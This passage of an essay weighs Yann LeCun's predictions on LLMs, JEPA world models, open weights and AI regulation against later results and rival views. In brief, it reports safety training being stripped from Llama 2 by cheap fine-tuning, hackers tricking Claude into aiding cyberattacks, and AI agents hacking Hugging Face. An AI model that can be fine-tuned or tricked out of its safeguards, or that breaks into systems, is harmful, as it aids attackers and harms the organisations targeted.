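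The robot also had a lot of help from people. For picking and placing, they did the high-level planning by giving it separate pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and finally in place. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. V-JEPA 2-AC is autoregressive when it predicts several steps ahead, so its errors accumulate too, as Assran and colleagues acknowledge. The robot keeps these errors under control by looking again after every action, much as a programming agent does by running its code.

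LeCun's usual example of high-level planning is a trip from his New York office to Paris. You decide to go to the airport before working out how to get a taxi, and you don't plan every muscle movement in advance. In 2024 he said nobody knew how to train a system to learn the right levels of detail for this kind of planning.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) made some progress. The team, which included LeCun and others at AMI Labs, stacked several JEPAs so that each level predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level chooses a rough route and gives the next level a subgoal. In a simulated maze, three levels raised a four-legged robot's success rate from 18% to 73% while using less computing power for planning. The higher levels kept track of the robot's position but dropped most of the detail about its legs, which is roughly what LeCun had hoped for. But a fourth level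 made the result worse, and even three levels did badly on a block-pushing task, probably because the training episodes were too short. The team also tested plans on video of real robots, but no robot carried them out.

Other results from 2026 are modest too. LeWorldModel, a JEPA with about 15 million parameters, plans up to 48 times faster than systems built on much larger models, according to French Tech Journal. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) tested it on a real robot arm in 20 tasks, each requiring the arm to reach a position only 1.5 seconds away. It succeeded in 10, and the paper's modified version succeeded in 14. In October an AMI robot planner scored 70% on picking and placing objects. The forecasting company FutureSearch objected that AMI used its own benchmark and didn't compare the planner with a frontier LLM. FutureSearch gave AMI a 15% chance of releasing a system that beats frontier LLMs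 on a recognised benchmark by the end of 2027.

LLMs have begun to control robots. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. This result can't be compared with AMI's 70% because the robots and tasks were too different. It is hard to reconcile with "completely helpless", but the 39 failures in simulation suggest that LeCun is right that robots still have a long way to go.

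### The calls

In a 2016 keynote at the machine-learning conference NIPS, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of it, supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. He later changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised", meaning that a system learns by predicting hidden parts of its own data, without human labels. This is his best prediction about AI, and it has held up very well, since LLMs get most of their knowledge this way. However, he had hoped for the same success with video, and reinforcement learning has turned out to be more important than his comparison implied.

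In October 2020, after Nabla, LeBrun's health company, had found OpenAI's GPT-3 unsafe for medical use, LeCun wrote on Facebook that the model was "perhaps mildly useful as a creative help". He compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. He was mostly right about GPT-3, which was unreliable. If the moon stands for human-level AI, it is still undecided whether the comparison holds, but language models have improved much more than his post suggested they would.

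LeCun's clearest failed prediction comes from an earlier interview with Fridman, in January 2022. He said that if you push a table, the object on it moves too, that no text explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By the end of that year, ChatGPT, which had learned from text, could correctly answer what happens to the object.

The "can't plan" post of 2023 has also failed, though it was a reasonable description of the models of the time. LeCun was sharing work by Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which had found that LLMs were bad at planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. A year later, the group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*). It solved 97.8% of the standard block problems, but 52.8% when they disguised the same problems with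 unfamiliar words, so it still relied partly on familiarity. The result nonetheless counts against LeCun's post, which was about autoregressive LLMs in general, because o1-preview is autoregressive.

His 2024 statement that LLMs cannot reason under any reasonable definition looks worse, because a reasonable definition would include the mathematics AI has since done. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most, but models reached 94% by September. In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

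At Davos in January 2025, LeCun predicted that the existing kind of LLM would last three to five years. Within five years, he said, "nobody in their right mind" would use LLMs, at least not as the central component of an AI system. The five-year prediction can't be settled until January 2030, but it isn't going well so far. Almost two years later, LLMs are still the central component of the leading chatbots and agents.

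ARPU reported that he has since repeated the forecast with a different qualification, that nobody would use "LLMs of the type that we have today". That version would be much easier to fulfill. Hardly anyone now chooses an LLM of the 2020 type, for example, but they have mostly switched to better LLMs. The forecast should therefore be judged by its Davos wording.

### When is it still an LLM?

French Tech Journal reports that LeCun and Gary Marcus, another prominent critic of LLMs, have said their claims about the technology's limits referred to a "pure LLM". The models that do advanced mathematics were also trained with reinforcement learning, and many use tools such as search engines and proof checkers. Whether these models are evidence against LeCun depends on which of his claims is being tested.

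A model trained with reinforcement learning is still an LLM, so this training can't be used to defend LeCun's claim that LLMs "can't plan". It changes the model's weights, but the model still produces one token after another, which was the feature LeCun objected to. ChatGPT had also been through reinforcement learning before he wrote that post. The training does matter for his claim about "just scaling up LLMs", since new training methods are more than scaling.

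LeCun can defend his position better by pointing to proof checkers. A checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Suppose an LLM has a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each independent attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. This uses the same formula as LeCun's error argument, but here repetition helps the LLM because the checker rejects the failed attempts.

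That is quite close to objective-driven AI, with the proof checker supplying the objective. LeCun was right that a model needs to do more than output its first answer. But the LLM still generates the candidate proofs, and it does so without a JEPA, the architecture he proposed.

It may also explain why LLMs have done so well at mathematics and programming. A computer can easily check a proof or run a program thousands of times, but a robot that drops a plate can't undo the mistake. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for physical tasks, where mistakes do more damage and accurate prediction matters more.

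The "pure LLM" defence conflicts with LeCun's criticism of the industry's investment, however. At Brown, he said the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". If today's models are not pure LLMs, the industry isn't betting on pure LLMs either, so he can't exclude these models when they succeed and still include them when he criticises the investment.

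### The argument with Hassabis

LeCun also objects to the term "artificial general intelligence", because he doesn't think human intelligence is general. In December 2025, he called the idea of general intelligence nonsense on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that with enough time, memory and data, a brain could in principle learn anything computable. He pointed out that people had invented chess and built airliners with brains that didn't evolve to do either.

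LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, then used a calculation to argue that people can do almost none of the possible simple visual tasks. He treated the optic nerve as a million fibres, each either on or off. A simple visual task gives a yes or no for every possible pattern of fibres, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. At 32 bits each, it can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different states, a vanishingly small fraction of the number of possible tasks.

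The calculation is right, but it applies to any machine anyone could build. Nearly all of those tasks are also random lists of yes-or-no answers that nobody would want to learn. Hassabis had already conceded that nothing finite is good at everything. LeCun has a better point about efficiency, since being able to learn something eventually is not much use if it takes impractically long. None of this shows whether LLMs can match people, who are the standard under either name.

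By September 2026, in the conference talk that Leiphone published, LeCun was proposing a more useful standard, which judges intelligence by how quickly a system learns a new task and how wide a range of tasks it can learn that way. He pointed out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still haven't built a car that can drive itself everywhere. On his standard, AI's successes in mathematics and programming count for less if the system needed enormous amounts of practice first. LLMs and world models can at least be compared on this standard by giving both an unfamiliar task and measuring how much practice each one needs.

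## His case for open models and against AI regulation and company warnings

LeCun's greatest fear about AI is that a handful of companies will control it. He therefore wants developers to release their models' weights and opposes laws that restrict research. When company heads warn of danger, he calls them manipulative or deluded.

### Why he wants models to be open

His main argument for open models is political. In February 2024 he told *Time* magazine that people would come to use AI to reach the digital world and knowledge in general. Whoever builds the assistants will then influence what people read about religion, history and elections. LeCun wants many assistants for the same reason a democracy needs many newspapers. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, but if someone releases one, others can adapt it to their own languages and values. Faisal (2026) reports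 in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that LeCun credits Meta's release of Llama 2 with jump-starting the modern AI industry.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that avoided subjects the Chinese government censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Within a month Perplexity, a company LeCun had invested in, retrained R1 to discuss them and published the new version, which no outsider could have done with a closed model.

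Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the investor Gavin Baker on X in 2026 that open weights help somewhat with concentrated power but mostly shift it to whoever has the most chips. That is true of the largest models, which need expensive hardware to run. But several companies can host the same open model, so no single company can alter it for everyone or take it away.

LeCun also says that openness makes AI safer because more people can inspect it. He compares open models to open-source software such as Linux, where outsiders find bugs that its developers missed. Outsiders do find problems in open models too. But most Linux users want security fixes and install them, whereas anyone who wants to keep a flaw in an open model can do so, because the developer can't remove the old copies.

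His claim that openness speeds up research is the easiest to defend. DeepSeek built on free tools and models from Meta, as LeCun pointed out when the company released R1.

### Weights that nobody can recall

In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Llama 2's chat models with one graphics processor and less than $200. They fine-tuned the models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, and the largest one then refused only about 1% of such requests. Perplexity used the same basic method to remove Chinese censorship. A developer that releases a model's weights can't allow one of these uses without allowing the other.

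LeCun has answered that a would-be terrorist can learn little from a language model that he couldn't find with a search engine, and that knowing how to make a weapon is much easier than making one. He also expects defenders to have better AI than criminals because they have more people and computing power. His reply was reasonable for the models of 2023, but it gets weaker as models become more useful to experts.

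In July 2026, Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the argument about defenders. He thinks attackers may have a large advantage in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, 박 reported. That is a good answer for closed models, but it almost counts against open ones, because people use fine-tuning to remove their safeguards.

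LeCun announced Llama 2 in July 2023 as open source, with a licence that allowed commercial use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objected within days because the licence prohibited some uses and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. These limits would affect few developers, so LeCun was right that the release was useful. But Meta also withheld the training data, which weakens his argument about inspection.

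### Have open models overtaken closed ones?

When R1 appeared, LeCun wrote that people should take it as a sign that open-source models were "surpassing proprietary ones", not that China was surpassing the United States. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) gives a milder Chinese version, in which open source is only catching up.

The English version has failed. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, but open models didn't go on to take the lead, and the best ones were still some months behind in late 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

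The milder version of his claim has held up. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best US models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

LeCun's contrast between China and open source has held up poorly, however, because the two advanced together. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes China as dominating open-weight models. Faisal still lists Meta among the companies offering them, but Meta no longer leads as it did when LeCun was its best-known advocate for openness.

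### Regulatory capture, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to benefit their own companies. He was replying on X to Max Tegmark, his opponent at the Munk Debate. He wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research, and that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

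Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Hinton answered a similar charge from the computer scientist Andrew Ng by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger.

LeCun had some grounds for suspicion. In May 2023 Altman had asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models, and an established company can afford licences more easily than a new one. But Altman also said that the rules should spare start-ups and open-source projects. In July 2026 Google and OpenAI, two of the three companies LeCun had accused, signed a letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios reported that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

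The accusation fared worse over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write, publish and follow a safety plan
- be able to shut down every copy under their control
- hire an outside auditor each year
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours
- withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or an attack causing $500 million in damage

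LeCun campaigned against the bill, saying that regulating research and development would be catastrophic for the AI industry and that the bill rested on imaginary existential risks. It probably wouldn't have killed many start-ups, since few could spend $100 million training one model. Even training the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released that July, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the bill's threshold.

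He had a better argument about future open models. If someone spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, the original developer would still have had duties for the fine-tuned version. A company that had given away the weights would have had no way to monitor what people did with them.

OpenAI, Google and LeCun's employer, Meta, opposed the bill, which weakens the claim that it was an attempt at regulatory capture by big AI companies. Anthropic asked for changes, then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The opponents got the result they wanted on 29 September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

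A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. AMI Labs raised its $1.03 billion after that law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect. The laws evidently didn't deter LeCun's investors, though one very famous founder's fundraising doesn't prove that regulation is harmless to start-ups.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut responded on X with an urgent call for regulation. LeCun replied that Murphy was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture and were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

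But the hackers had used a closed model, so the report was a weak argument for closed models. They had tricked Claude into helping, and only a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts, which is one advantage of keeping control of a model. Security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for others to check, so "dubious" was partly fair. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it became much harder to doubt that AI could break into real systems.

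Amodei's general answer to the charge is that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cites the exemptions in both California bills and says Anthropic objected that SB 1047 set its threshold too low. In his July post for Anthropic, he wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He supports export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

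LeCun has most reason to worry about the tests. If a model fails because it helps users make a virus, a closed company can add filters, monitor its customers and try again. But an open developer has to make the model safe even after strangers have retrained it, which nobody knows how to do reliably. The same test could therefore keep the strongest open models off the market without banning them. Amodei would say that this is the right result if the models are dangerous, and that testing is the way to find out. He and LeCun disagree mainly about how dangerous the models are, and the accusation of regulatory capture does little to settle that.

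### Amodei, Musk and the effective altruists

LeCun has wavered between calling Amodei dishonest and calling him deluded. In the 2025 Threads post, he said Amodei either was dishonest or had a superiority complex. In April 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model over cybersecurity concerns, he called the episode "BS from self-delusion", as reported in Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). In October he called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". On 22 November he again accused Amodei of acting deliberately, writing on X that "Dario's spiel since GPT-2" had been about hyping dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and Amodei would stay in control.

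These explanations don't fit together very well, because someone who sincerely overestimates the danger isn't inventing it to get rid of competitors. Many people are both sincere and self-interested, but if that's true here, LeCun still has to make his original case that the warnings are wrong.

His argument is stronger for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in February 2019, when Amodei was one of its research leaders. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. 观察者网 notes that when Cornell researchers later tested how credible its output was, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 of a smaller version already available. The caution looks excessive in hindsight. However, OpenAI released the full weights that November, which counts against the idea that it was starting a campaign against open models.

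In the November posts LeCun compared Amodei's position to the "Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic". He had also made a printing press comparison in June, but in Anthropic's favour. The US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and LeCun called this a medieval practice to keep people stupid (Kitson, 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). Both times he wanted people to have access to AI.

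LeCun blames much of the fear on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its priorities. He told Forlini that it was "super toxic" and that its adherents in AI labs were paranoid. As evidence of Amodei's involvement, he mentioned that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two philanthropies aligned with the movement. Amodei denies being an adherent, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views. By November LeCun was calling the movement "a messianic cult" that "basically owns Anthropic". Its influence on the company's early years is well documented, but it doesn't literally own Anthropic, whose largest investors include Amazon and Google.

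He made a similar complaint about Elon Musk. In May 2024, when Musk was recruiting for his company xAI, LeCun advised people to join if they could stand a boss who claimed that their work would kill everyone and must be paused. Musk asked what science LeCun had done in the past five years. LeCun said he had published more than 80 technical papers since January 2022, and Musk told him to try harder.

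The jab about xAI had some substance, since Musk launched the company a few months after signing a 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause. But Musk doesn't fit the theory that people warn about AI in order to outlaw open models. He released the weights of xAI's first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, and supported SB 1047 that August.

### Would a self-interested company wait six weeks?

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies and governments to slow the development of frontier AI. LeCun came closest to answering him in Seoul the next month. Asked about the slowdown that Amodei and Altman wanted, he said, according to 박, that current AI only reproduced knowledge people had already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. Those are large exceptions. AI companies use software to build better AI, so progress in software is a large part of what worries Amodei.

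In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed legislation that would include outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

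The delay doesn't fit LeCun's charge very well. It gives competitors, including the Chinese developers of open models, time to catch up. It also came at an awkward moment for Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public and had already seen them slip below their initial price.

There are still selfish reasons to slow down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. Amodei writes that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. The six-week delay is also very short compared with the many years of slowdown that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks are needed to make the risk very small (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The delay is therefore modest evidence against the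 theory that Amodei's warnings are only a commercial tactic, and almost no evidence about whether they are correct.

Anthropic's warnings have probably done it more harm than the delay. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics accused the company of helping cause the June ban on foreign access to its models. The *Financial Times* found that about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and Altman.

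In May 2026 LeCun said that AI executives had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". In October he told Forlini that their talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The second remark weakens his case, apparently without his noticing, because a wish to sell more AI doesn't explain such bad marketing very well.

### Frightened teenagers

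LeCun also argues that the warnings themselves do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, he says that a small proportion of high school students are "actually kind of depressed" because they have read that AI will take their jobs and cause human extinction. He cites no study or survey.

In *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, Angelo (2026) found no research on how warnings about jobs affect high school students. The nearest evidence is a Gallup poll in which 31% of people aged 14 to 29 said they were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22% a year earlier. The poll doesn't show that they were depressed, or that Amodei's interviews caused their anxiety or anger.

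Some teenagers have probably taken talk of extinction badly, and LeCun is right that people who make such statements should think about who is listening. But a frightening warning can be true, and if the danger is real, the distress is a reason to explain it carefully and say what people can do about it. LeCun thinks the distress is pointless because he has already concluded that there is no danger.

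### Jobs

Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. LeCun replied on X in April 2026 that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labour market. He wrote that people should ignore Altman, Bengio, Hinton and LeCun himself on this subject and listen to economists. Despite this advice, he gave Axios his own view about two weeks later, in May, calling the idea of AI erasing 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". He said that new jobs would replace the old ones and that new technologies had historically taken about 15 years to deliver their productivity gains.

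The economists' evidence is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs, which supports LeCun. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

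The 19% gap compares these young people with their peers, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 among the peers, for example, a 19% gap would leave the exposed group at about 89. Some of the gap would come from the fall in the exposed group's employment, and the rest from growth among its peers. Employers can also produce such a gap by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

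Economists disagree about the cause. Google economists blamed interest rates when an earlier version of the study came out, Fortune (2026) reported. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked surveys of Danish workers to official records, found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours in the first two years after ChatGPT. Anthropic's own labour tracker showed no broad difference in unemployment between occupations exposed to AI and the rest, Capacity reported. But SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites studies that found similar damage to young workers' hiring in the US and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap has widened steadily since they first documented it in August 2025.

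LeCun's forecast that AI will not cause mass unemployment is holding up so far, but it remains undecided because Amodei's five-year window runs until 2030. US unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026, according to Capacity. LeCun's claim that AI is "just another set of tools" is too vague to score. As for his advice to listen to economists, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced in July 2026 that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined leading economists and AI researchers in "We Must Act Now", a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation.
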